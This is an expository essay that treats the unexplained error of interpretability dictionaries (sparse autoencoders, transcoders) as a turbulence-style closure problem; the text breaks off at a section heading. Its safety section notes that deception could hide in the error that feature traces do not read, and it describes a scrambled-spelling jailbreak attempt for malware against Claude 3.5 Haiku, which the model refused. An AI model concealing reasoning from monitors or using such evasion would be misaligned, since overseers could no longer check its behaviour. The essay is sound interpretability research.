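# Treating the Unexplained Error of Interpretability Dictionaries as a Closure Problem

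## Sparse dictionaries, the error they leave, and what a closure problem is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Its most popular tool for language models is the sparse dictionary, a long learned list of directions used to approximate each internal state of the network as a combination of a few readable features. The approximation leaves part of each state unexplained, and the network still uses that part in its computations.

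Fluid dynamicists have long dealt with a problem of the same form. A weather model cannot follow every gust of wind, so it follows the large movements of the air and has to estimate how the small ones affect them. A rule that supplies this estimate is called a closure, and finding one is the closure problem. For a dictionary, the corresponding question is how well the readable features alone can predict the unexplained part's effect on the next step of the computation.

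### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions. Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, add their outputs to the vector. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, adds its own:

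x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Since every component only adds, the vector at any depth is a running total of what earlier layers added. Researchers call it the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. An activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, two open models that many dictionary studies use.

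Those numbers mean little individually, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as few of them occur at once. If that is right, we can read activations by learning a list of many more directions than an activation has dimensions, then describing each activation with a few of them.

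A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network of two layers. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation x into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + b′)

c = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b and b′ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is one direction of the dictionary. The output c is the resolved state, the part of the activation that the dictionary reconstructs. The dictionary error is the rest:

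e = x − c

Training adjusts the matrices, over a very large number of activations, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − c‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared size of the error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, which discourages the use of many features. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, so even careful training leaves some error. A dictionary with as many active features as the activation has dimensions could reproduce the activation almost trivially, but this would not help us understand the network.

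As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every feature strength towards zero, so even a correctly identified feature is given too low a strength. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty, keep only the k largest entries of z, and train on the squared error alone. Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, uses a learned threshold for each feature instead.

### Imitating a layer instead of copying an activation

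A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the next layer transforms it. A transcoder has the same architecture but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input x, so the first term of its loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Its dictionary error is therefore the part of the MLP's output that it fails to produce, which is a missing piece of the layer's computation rather than of an activation's description.

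The change of target makes it easier to trace how features influence one another. The strength of the link between two autoencoder features on either side of an MLP changes with every input. If we ignore attention, the link between two transcoder features in different layers is the earlier feature's activation on the current prompt multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights alone to guess the role of one feature. The tokens that would activate it most strongly included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it fires on Eastern European, mostly Polish, surnames.

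*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. The largest version for an 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Errors in such a model can compound from layer to layer.

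To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention patterns and add the missing amounts back in as constants. By construction, the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Each constant appears as an error node in the resulting graph of which feature influenced which. Error nodes feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them and they have no interpretation, so the graph shows the missing amounts without explaining them.

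### How much a dictionary leaves out

Researchers describe a dictionary's sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. The most common measure of its accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activation:

FVU = mean of ‖x − c‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the average every time. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as a normalised mean squared error.

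FVU weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, but later layers may weight directions quite differently. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the activation vector for a concept into a small component, built from directions with a strong estimated influence on the model's output, and the remainder. The small component held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching component of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. The experiment does not show that dictionaries miss such components, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an FVU of 5% means 5% of the model's behaviour is unexplained.

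The spliced loss is a more behavioural measure. The experimenter replaces the activation x at one layer with the reconstruction c, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the network predicts the next token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), splicing a reconstruction into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small model, raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens among which the model's prediction is spread, so lower is better. A year later Gao and colleagues spliced a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

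These results depend heavily on the scale used. The same GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% on another common scale, where 100% is the intact network and 0% is the network with that layer's activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages the network so much that even a poor reconstruction scores very well by comparison. Other groups use the average activation for 0%, and Shi and colleagues caution that scores with different baselines need separate interpretation. The dictionary's training text also matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a study of GPT-2 small in which reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the dictionary was trained on text from the task at hand, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

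### The constant in the scaling law

The obvious remedy is a bigger dictionary. Gao and colleagues measured how far it goes by training many dictionaries on one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and fitting a formula for the normalised error L in terms of the number of features n and the number active at once, k:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Only the first part depends on the dictionary size n, and it falls as n grows. With the published coefficients for k = 32, A is about 1.49, α about 0.16 and B about 0.20. The formula then gives an error of 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.30 for one of 16 million. Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the first part by about 11%, so halving that part takes a dictionary roughly seventy times as wide. Allowing more active features lowers the constant B only slightly, to about 0.18 at k = 128.

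Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve of the same shape to Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 60 active features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their constant is 0.186, and the GPT-4 formula gives 0.189 at that sparsity. The models, layers and training methods all differ, so the close match may be a coincidence.

Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a constant. They suggest it may arise because activations contain kinds of structure other than sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. As a check, they trained dictionaries on Gaussian noise, where the error fell far more slowly with width (an exponent of about −0.04, against −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations).

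Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose that the shape of the set of activations is another source of error. A few directions can span a flat patch of a surface, but a curved surface bends away from any flat patch, and the gap becomes error. They trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they set independently. Dimension mostly governed how fast the error fell with width. Curvature was the best predictor of the error at the largest width, and the dictionaries reconstructed exactly flat surfaces essentially perfectly. The evidence from real networks is weaker. Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 dictionaries across all 68 layers of the two Gemma models, but most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, too few to tell whether the error levels off at a constant or keeps falling slowly. At the six layers with enough widths,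 the fitted constant was higher where curvature and dimension were higher.

Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having a direction for each one. Such a dictionary would be a look-up table and would explain nothing, but its possibility makes the claim "no dictionary can remove this error" literally false. The constant is an extrapolation from the widths and training methods tried so far, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether it would remain at infinite width. For deciding whether to trust an explanation in practice, that question matters less than the slow decline of the error, because readable dictionaries of any size now in prospect will leave a sizeable error.

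The fitted constant is often called "dark matter". Chris Olah originally used the term, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for features so rare that they might be effectively impossible to extract. He noted that a dictionary with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Engels and colleagues later used the term for all the activation variance that a dictionary fails to explain.

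The two meanings can differ greatly. A feature for one coffee shop has almost no effect on an FVU averaged over ordinary text, yet it may be all that matters on the one prompt that mentions the shop.

### Why the error worries safety researchers

Suppose a researcher traces a model's answer through its features and finds nothing resembling deception. This finding covers only the resolved state c. The error e is still in the residual stream, and later layers take it as input, so the trace doesn't rule out deception that depends on e.

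Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, scrambling the spelling and capital letters to get around its safeguards. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from, which is what a safety researcher would want to know. They say this is not surprising, because the prompt looked little like the text on which they had trained the transcoder. This is only one prompt, but safety questions tend to arise with attacks and other strange inputs, which a dictionary is likely to fit worst.

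Better training data can reduce some of this error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work in which dictionaries trained on general web text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did. But better data will not be enough if there are always further inputs that nobody thought to include. Engels and colleagues also found that much of the error is predictable from the activation itself, so it can't be dismissed as random noise. Even a low error would not prove that an explanation is correct, because a transcoder could match every output in its training data and still compute a different function, with large errors on other inputs.

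So the size of the error is a poor guide to its importance. A small error that determines whether the model refuses matters more than a large one that has no effect on later layers. Safety researchers need to know how the error affects the rest of the computation, which is the kind of question the study of closures addresses.

### Why averaging leaves an unknown term

Take two numbers, 1 and 3. Their mean is 2, and the square of the mean is 4. Their squares are 1 and 9, and the mean of the squares is 5. Writing ⟨u⟩ for the mean of a quantity u:

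⟨u²⟩ − ⟨u⟩² = 5 − 4 = 1

The gap arises because squaring is nonlinear. With doubling, which is linear, the order would make no difference. Doubling 1 and 3 and then averaging gives 4, as does averaging them first and then doubling.

The gap is a problem because the mean does not determine it. The numbers 2 and 2 also have mean 2, but their gap is 0, while the numbers 0 and 4 have the same mean and a gap of 4.

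Now let the two numbers change over time, each falling at a rate equal to its own square. After a time step of 0.1, the 1 has become 0.9 and the 3 has become 2.1, so the mean is 1.5. Applying the same rule to the mean alone gives 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 instead. The correct equation for the mean contains ⟨u²⟩, the equation for ⟨u²⟩ contains ⟨u³⟩, and so on without end. This is called a closure problem because the list of equations never closes. To close it, one has to estimate the unknown term using only the quantities one has kept.

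Sanderse, Stinis and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Machine Learning for Closure Models in Multiscale Problems*, put the general case as follows. There is a full state u, a law F that governs it, and a reduction that turns u into a simpler state ⟨u⟩. One can apply the law to the full state and then reduce the result, or reduce first and apply the law to what is left. The two orders usually disagree, and the disagreement is the unknown term:

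C = ⟨F(u)⟩ − F(⟨u⟩)

A closure is a rule m(⟨u⟩) that approximates C without access to u. Sanderse and colleagues describe finding a good closure as often "more an art than a science". The same problem is called "parameterization" in climate science, "upscaling" in oil and gas reservoir studies and "coarse graining" in molecular dynamics.

### Turbulence, where closures grew up

The motion of a fluid such as water, whose density hardly changes, follows the Navier–Stokes equation:

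∂u/∂t + ∇·(u⊗u) + ∇p − ν∇²u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure (divided by the density) and ν the viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. The velocity at a point changes because the moving fluid carries its own momentum along, pressure pushes the fluid, and viscosity evens out differences in velocity. The only nonlinear term is u⊗u, the table of all products of two velocity components.

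Suppose now that ⟨u⟩ is a local average, in which each point takes a weighted mean of the velocities around it. Eddies much larger than the averaging width come through nearly intact, and much smaller ones disappear. Averaging passes straight through the linear terms, but in the product term the gap from the two-number example comes back:

∂⟨u⟩/∂t + ∇·(⟨u⟩⊗⟨u⟩) + ∇⟨p⟩ − ν∇²⟨u⟩ = −∇·τ

τ = ⟨u⊗u⟩ − ⟨u⟩⊗⟨u⟩

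The left side is the original equation applied to the large eddies alone. The term τ on the right, called the subgrid stress, is the flow's version of the "5 minus 4" difference, computed at every point for every pair of velocity components. It acts on the large eddies like an additional force.

The small eddies are u − ⟨u⟩, the part of the velocity that the average removed. The subgrid stress τ is their effect on the large eddies, including the effect of interactions between the two. Very different patterns of small eddies can produce the same τ, and a simulation only has to get τ right, so it does not have to reconstruct the lost detail.

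In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the eddies are so small that viscosity turns their motion into heat. This energy cascade carries energy, on average, from large scales to small. A simulation that leaves out the small scales without replacing their effect removes this drain, so energy builds up in the eddies that remain. The oldest closures therefore treat the small eddies as extra friction. But at a given place and moment, energy can also flow from small eddies to large ones, which is called backscatter. When researchers average fully resolved flows, they find that backscatter is almost as common locally as forward transfer. Treating the small eddies as friction can therefore give the right total energy transfer but the wrong direction at nearly half of the points.

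The more a simulation leaves out, the more its closure has to model. Direct numerical simulation computes every eddy down to the smallest and needs no closure, but it requires too much computation for most practical flows, such as the air around a car. The Reynolds-averaged equations keep only the mean flow. All the turbulent fluctuations go into the unknown term, which is much larger as a result, so the results depend heavily on the closure. Large-eddy simulation, which Joseph Smagorinsky proposed in 1963 for simulating currents in the atmosphere, lies in between. It computes the large eddies and uses a closure only for those below the averaging width. Of the three, large-eddy simulation is the closest to a dictionary, which also keeps a detailed but incomplete version of the state.

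### What could carry over to dictionaries

Treating dictionary error as a closure problem is a proposal. No published work appears to have applied a turbulence closure to this error, and the closest work is a 2026 research agenda called "scale-aware interpretability". In the proposed analogy, the activation x corresponds to the full flow, the resolved state c to the large eddies, and the error e to the small ones. The missing term m, the change that e causes in the next layer's resolved state, corresponds to the subgrid stress. A closure would be a rule that estimates m from c.

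Much of the physics of turbulence has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The Navier–Stokes equation is the same at every moment, whereas each layer of a network has its own weights. Eddies can be ordered by size, and energy passes between sizes under a conservation law, but features have no agreed order from large to small, and nobody has identified a conserved quantity that passes from readable features into the error. The average in a large-eddy simulation is linear and the same everywhere, while a dictionary is nonlinear and learned from data. Results from turbulence theory are therefore not evidence about language models and at most suggest what to measure.

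The purpose differs as well. Fluid dynamicists want closures because the full simulation takes too much computation. A researcher with access to a language model can already run the full computation, but nobody can read it. A closure would be useful because it would show how far the readable part determines what happens next.

That access also makes the proposal unusually easy to test. For any stored activation, a researcher can compute the missing term exactly by running the next layer once on x and once on c alone, then comparing the two resolved states. The researcher can then measure how much of the missing term a rule based on c can predict on new text, and test whether the error acts like friction on average and whether the features missed by a small dictionary have a similar effect to those missed by a larger one.

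Sanderse and colleagues warn that fluid simulations with very accurate closures can still drift or become unstable once they run on their own outputs. A closure for a network would therefore have to be tested over many layers while running on its own outputs, not just on stored activations. It would also have to be tested on prompts like the scrambled malware request, because a closure can have a tiny average error on ordinary text and still fail completely on such prompts.

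## The missing term: a network's forward pass in dictionary coordinates

To test a closure for a network, we first need to define exactly what it should predict. Let F be everything one layer does to an activation x, so that x_next = F(x). Let S be the dictionary map, which encodes an activation and then decodes it, so that c = S(x) and e = x − c. The next layer has its own dictionary, with map S_next.

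The next resolved state is the next dictionary's reconstruction of the next activation:

c_next = S_next(F(x)) = S_next(F(c + e))

Someone who had only the readable features could still run the layer on c alone and encode the result, which would give S_next(F(c)). The missing term m is the difference:

m = S_next(F(c + e)) − S_next(F(c))

c_next = S_next(F(c)) + m

The last line is exact for any network and any dictionary, however poor, because m is defined to make it true. How much of m a rule can predict from c is an empirical question.

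This differs slightly from the general formula of Sanderse and colleagues, which compares the reduced result with F(⟨u⟩) directly. Here F(c) also passes through S_next, because the next dictionary usually cannot express F(c) exactly. Without that step, the missing term would also include the next dictionary's reconstruction error on F(c).

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied something very close to S_next(F(c)) for a single MLP. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output. Their function decodes the input features, runs the MLP and encodes the result. To make this function readable, they penalized its derivatives during training, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The function has no term for the dictionary error, so it describes what the readable features would do on their own.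 The difference between that and what the network does is m.

The split between the two terms is partly conventional. The network would probably never produce c by itself, so F(c) may be odd for reasons unrelated to e's contents. A researcher could instead run the layer on c plus the average error. This would change m but not c_next, and a closure that can use any function of c could absorb the change.

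### Why the size of the error is the wrong target

Suppose a feature in the next dictionary switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, as in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and that the threshold is 1. Running the layer on c alone gives a sum of 0.99, so the feature is off. If the error adds 0.02, the sum becomes 1.01 and the feature's strength goes from 0 to 1.01.

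Suppose c alone gives a sum of −12, and the error raises it to −2. This shift is 500 times larger, but the feature is off either way. If every other feature is also off either way, m is zero.

A closure therefore has to supply m but need not reconstruct e. The error can still matter when m = 0 at one layer. It has no effect on the next resolved state, but it usually stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it. The network's final output also depends on the whole activation, not just on c.

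### Expanding the missing term

If e is small, we can approximate m with a Taylor series. Write G(x) for S_next(F(x)), J for the matrix of its first derivatives at c (the Jacobian), and H for its second derivatives there:

m ≈ J e + ½ H[e, e]

The first term is proportional to the error, and the second depends on products of pairs of its components. A closure does not have access to e, so the best it can do, in terms of mean squared error, is to predict the average of m over all activations that share the same c. Writing E[· | c] for that average:

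E[m | c] ≈ J E[e | c] + ½ E[H[e, e] | c]

To first order, a closure only needs the average error for each c. If that average is zero, the first-order term cancels, but the second-order term generally doesn't, because it depends on the errors' variances and covariances. Turbulence is simpler because the nonlinear term of the Navier–Stokes equation is a product of two velocities, so its expansion ends at second order. The expansion for a transformer layer does not end, because the layer contains activation functions, normalisation and attention.

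There is some evidence that the first-order term accounts for much of a feature's effect. Farnik and colleagues took one MLP of Pythia-410M, lowered the strength of one active input feature by 1 (the median strength was 2.5), and compared the size of the change in an output feature with the derivative's prediction. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs. In many of the nonlinear cases, the output feature stayed at zero up to a threshold, then jumped and followed a straight line.

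I would not read this as showing that m is mostly linear in e.

Farnik and colleagues changed one feature at a time, but a function can be linear in each feature separately and still depend on products of features. They tested only features that were already active, whereas an error can switch on inactive ones. Their training penalty also made the function more linear than it is with ordinary dictionaries. Finally, derivatives don't predict jumps at a threshold. In the example above, the derivative at 0.99 is zero, yet the feature jumps to 1.01.

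### A toy network with a rare large effect

A network with only two numbers in its state shows how these quantities can come apart. Call the numbers a and r. The dictionary contains a direction for a but none for r:

S(a, r) = (a, 0)

F(a, r) = (a + r², r)

Each layer adds the square of r to a and carries r forward unchanged. The resolved state is c = (a, 0) and the error is e = (0, r). Running the layer on c alone leaves a unchanged, so the missing term is the r² that the full layer adds to a.

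Let a have a variance of 1 at the first layer, and let r be independent of it. On most inputs r is 0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability. On one input in a thousand it is 2 or −2. The average of r is zero, and the rest is arithmetic:

variance of r = 0.999 × 0.09 + 0.001 × 4 ≈ 0.094

FVU = 0.094 / 1.094 ≈ 8.6%

The rare inputs contribute only 0.004 / 1.094, or about 0.4 percentage points, to the FVU, which is too little to notice. The FVU is also far lower than Gao and colleagues' formula gives for their largest GPT-4 dictionary.

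| | Ordinary inputs | Rare inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Size of the error | 0.3 | 2 |
| Missing term m | 0.09 | 4 |
| Contribution to the FVU | 8.2 points | 0.4 points |

The missing term is small compared with the usual variation in a on ordinary inputs, but it is four standard deviations on rare ones. A gradient computed at c doesn't reveal this, because the derivative of r² is zero at r = 0 and the first-order effect is therefore zero on every input. Anyone fitting a closure to this network will also see an m of 0.09 on 999 out of 1,000 inputs.

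### Why a closure may need memory

So far e has been a given, but the network computes it too. Write g(x) for the total output that a layer's attention heads and MLP add to the residual stream, so that F(x) = x + g(x). Then the next error is:

e_next = e + g(x) − (c_next − c)

The new error is the old error plus the layer's output, minus the change in the resolved state. Since g(x) depends on c as well as e, the readable features at one layer help determine the error at the next. Circuit graphs leave out this dependence because their error nodes have no inputs.

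Earlier resolved states can therefore carry information about the current error that the current resolved state lacks. In the toy network, a₁ = a₀ + r² and a₂ = a₁ + r². We can't determine r² from a₁ alone, but it equals a₁ − a₀, so a₂ = 2a₁ − a₀. This formula is exact even on the rare inputs, and no closure that uses only the current layer can match it.

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed in the 1960s, makes this idea general. It is easiest to see when everything is linear. Suppose that c and e are single numbers and each layer does the following:

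c_next = A₁₁c + A₁₂e

e_next = A₂₁c + A₂₂e

Starting from c₀ and e₀, we can substitute the second equation into the first until only the initial error is left. After three layers:

c₃ = A₁₁c₂ + A₁₂A₂₁c₁ + A₁₂A₂₂A₂₁c₀ + A₁₂A₂₂²e₀

The first term, which physicists call the Markovian term, depends on the current resolved state. The next two depend on earlier resolved states and make up the memory. The last term, called the "noise", is the deterministic effect of the initial error, which people treat as random because they usually do not know it.

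A₂₂, the fraction of the error that survives a layer, determines how far back the memory reaches. If A₂₂ is 0.5, the influence of earlier layers halves with each step back, and if it is 1, the influence never fades. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive the same three terms for linear systems in continuous time, with a weight on a spring as one example. If we record only the weight's position, the Markovian term in their formula is zero, because the position alone does not determine which way the weight is moving. The memory term gives all past positions equal influence. A residual stream may be closer to this case than to one where the influence fades quickly, since it carries errors forward by default.

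For nonlinear systems the equation has the same three parts and is still exact, but computing the memory usually requires solving the full system. The formalism therefore gives only the form a closure should take. Gupta and Lermusiaux (2021), in *Neural Closure Models for Dynamical Systems*, note that the noise term vanishes if nothing is unresolved at the start. A language model nearly meets this condition, because its first activation is the embedding of a known token. Given the prompt, one could compute e₀ and every later error, but that would mean running the network, and a closure with memory is only informative if it is much simpler than the network.

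### Memory in deep networks and in turbulence

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, applied the formalism to neural networks by treating depth as time. They project probability distributions over activations, or the average output the network then produces from each possible activation, rather than the activations themselves. These distributions and averages change linearly from layer to layer even when the network is nonlinear, so the formalism's linear projections apply to them. The projection may differ between layers.

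They also prove that the memory fades exponentially with depth under certain conditions, such as when the weights are small. When they kept certain weights below 0.1 while training a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the memory term came from a remainder less than a thousandth the size of the output function. They say the term is not guaranteed to be small without such a limit.

The other condition is random noise added at every layer, which makes memory fade whatever the weights are. In very wide networks, the bound requires noise of up to ±0.5 at the first layer, ±1.5 at the second and ±9.5 at the tenth, while the signal stays between −1 and 1. No useful network runs under such conditions. They are sufficient but not necessary, so memory could still fade in ordinary networks, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Venturi and Li's examples are small tanh networks, not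 transformers, and they do not involve dictionaries.

Their framework could in principle accommodate a projection that replaces any function of the activation with its average over all activations with the same c. This operation is linear, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, even though S has neither property. The main difficulty would be estimating these averages in thousands of dimensions.

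In fluid dynamics, memory has improved closures. Gupta and Lermusiaux compared learned closures with and without past states on problems including a moving shock wave and models of marine ecosystems. The closures with memory predicted better over long periods and needed smaller networks. In *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*, Freitas, de Wit and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the acceleration of particles drifting in a turbulent flow from the particles around them. Without memory, the model strongly underestimated how often extreme accelerations occur. With five earlier states added, its predicted distribution of accelerations came close to the full simulation's, even for very rare events. This result is only about turbulence, but it is a reason to try adding memory to a network's closure before concluding that rare effects are unpredictable.

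*Neural delay differential equations* (Monsel, Semeraro and colleagues, 2024) shows that a finite number of past observations can almost always reproduce the observed dynamics exactly, if that number is at least twice the intrinsic dimension of the full state. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state among those that actually occur. The theorem does not guarantee an exact closure for a language model. It assumes smooth dynamics that can run backwards, but a network's layers need not be invertible and dictionaries with thresholds are not smooth. Gemma 2 2B also has only 26 layers of history, although each provides a whole vector.

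### When the readable part is enough

The opposite case is a resolved state that needs no help from the error. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a coarse description informationally closed if knowing the full microscopic state would not improve predictions of its future. They compare this with software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the electrons in its transistors. For one layer of a network, the condition is:

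I(x; c_next | c) = 0

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning x would reduce the uncertainty about c_next once c is known. A layer is deterministic, so x determines c_next. If x adds no information about c_next beyond what c provides, then c must also determine c_next. In that case m is also a function of c, since m = c_next − S_next(F(c)).

This does not require m to be zero. Suppose a dictionary shrinks every activation to nine-tenths of its true value. The error is then c/9, and m may be large, but both are functions of c. A perfect closure therefore exists, and the error adds no information beyond c.

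The condition also has to hold beyond the next layer, because part of an error could pass through ten layers without changing any resolved state and then change the resolved state at the eleventh. The definition Rosas and colleagues use covers this case because it applies to predictions any number of steps ahead.

When closure is only approximate, an average amount of information can mislead in the same way as the FVU. In the toy network, the only thing that x adds to a is whether the input is one of the rare ones. This averages about 0.011 bits per input, so the network looks almost closed. If an attacker supplied these normally rare inputs half of the time, the average would rise to a full bit. Exact closure doesn't depend on frequency, because if c_next is a function of c throughout some body of text, it remains so however often each passage occurs. But it may not hold for activations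 that the text never produces.

The same limit applies to editing features. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to a causal version, in which intervening on the coarse variables is enough to determine coarse outcomes. This guarantee requires that researchers observe the full system, which they can do with a network, and that the interventions respect the system's usual probabilities. Turning a feature up by hand may violate the second condition by combining c with an e that never normally accompanies it.

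The condition can also hold trivially. Feature strengths are real numbers, and a few dozen of them can carry a lot of information. If no two activations in practice share exactly the same c, then c identifies x, and the condition holds even if the only rule connecting c to m is an enormous look-up table. The practical test is whether a reasonably simple rule predicts m on new text.

### Where the mathematics departs from fluids

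Unlike the filter in a large-eddy simulation, a dictionary map is not linear, because adding two activations can switch features on or off.

Applying S twice need not give the same result as applying it once, either. If a dictionary subtracts 1 from every feature strength, a strength of 10 becomes 9, and encoding the reconstruction again gives 8. If a layer that does nothing comes next, followed by the same dictionary, the next resolved state is 9 but S_next(F(c)) is 8, so m is 1 even though the layer computed nothing. Many fluid filters also change their own output, as blurring a photograph twice blurs it further, but they are linear, so the effect is easy to work out. For a dictionary, researchers should measure S(c) − c separately so that they do not mistake it for the network's computation.

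The dictionary also changes from layer to layer, while a simulation usually keeps the same filter throughout. A direction missing from one dictionary may be present in the next, and its contribution then moves from the error into the resolved state even if the layer leaves it unchanged. Each layer may also need its own closure. A forward pass ends after a few dozen layers, which is too few to judge a closure by the long-run averages that fluid dynamicists often use for simulations.

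Attention makes F act on the activations at all of a prompt's tokens together, so m at one token depends on the errors at earlier tokens as well as its own. For the last token of a 1,000-token prompt, that is up to 1,000 error vectors. An error can also change the attention pattern, and so change which earlier tokens supply information. A closure can use the resolved states at all of these tokens, but one that treats each token separately will leave out every effect between tokens. In the scrambled malware request, the errors on the scrambled words could have contributed to the refusal only through attention.

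## What the dictionary error contains

A closure uses only the resolved state, so how well it can work depends on what the dictionary left out. If the dictionary's only fault is that it shrinks every activation by the same factor, the resolved state determines the error exactly. If it lacks a feature that occurs independently of all the others, the resolved state carries no information about that feature. The FVU does not distinguish these two faults.

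### Where the error comes from

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of feature directions yᵢ with strengths wᵢ, only a few of them nonzero at a time, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can express:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + dense(x)

A dictionary of limited size learns only the more common features, and gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong. Its error then has three terms:

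e = absent features + dense(x) + introduced error

The introduced error is the difference between what the learned features actually contribute and the dictionary's estimate of that contribution. It includes shrinkage and encoder errors.

There is good evidence that dictionaries lack some features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding all the features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by about 10%.

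But a low error does not prove that the learned features are the right ones. Shi and colleagues also describe a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. Two common kinds of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, the dictionaries found 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

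Curved structure is harder to classify. For example, times of day might be represented as points on a circle. If only one feature may be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%. If two may be active at once, four directions leave no error. So a curve need not cause error, but it can use up features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out that a dictionary may cover a circle with ever more features instead of learning rarer ones. Error caused by a common curved concept would then appear as missing features for other concepts.

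Real dictionaries do seem to use features this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the curves matter to the computation. The dictionaries represented each curve with overlapping features that far outnumber the dimensions it occupies.

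The encoder's mistakes appear to be a small part of the error. An encoder chooses the active features with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which may not find the best combination. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower step-by-step search limited to the same number of active features. The FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, though a better search might reduce it further.

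Shrinkage is probably small too, at least in recent dictionaries. The penalty λ‖z‖₁ lowers the best strength for a feature from its true value a to a − λ/2, the z that minimizes (a − z)² + λz. Gemma Scope does not penalize strengths in this way, yet Engels and colleagues found its reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations. This need not be shrinkage, because leaving out a perpendicular component with 19% of the squared length also shortens a vector by 10% (0.9² = 0.81). O'Neill and colleagues measured the best rescaling factor for Gemma Scope reconstructions directly and found that it was close to 1.

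### How much a linear map predicts

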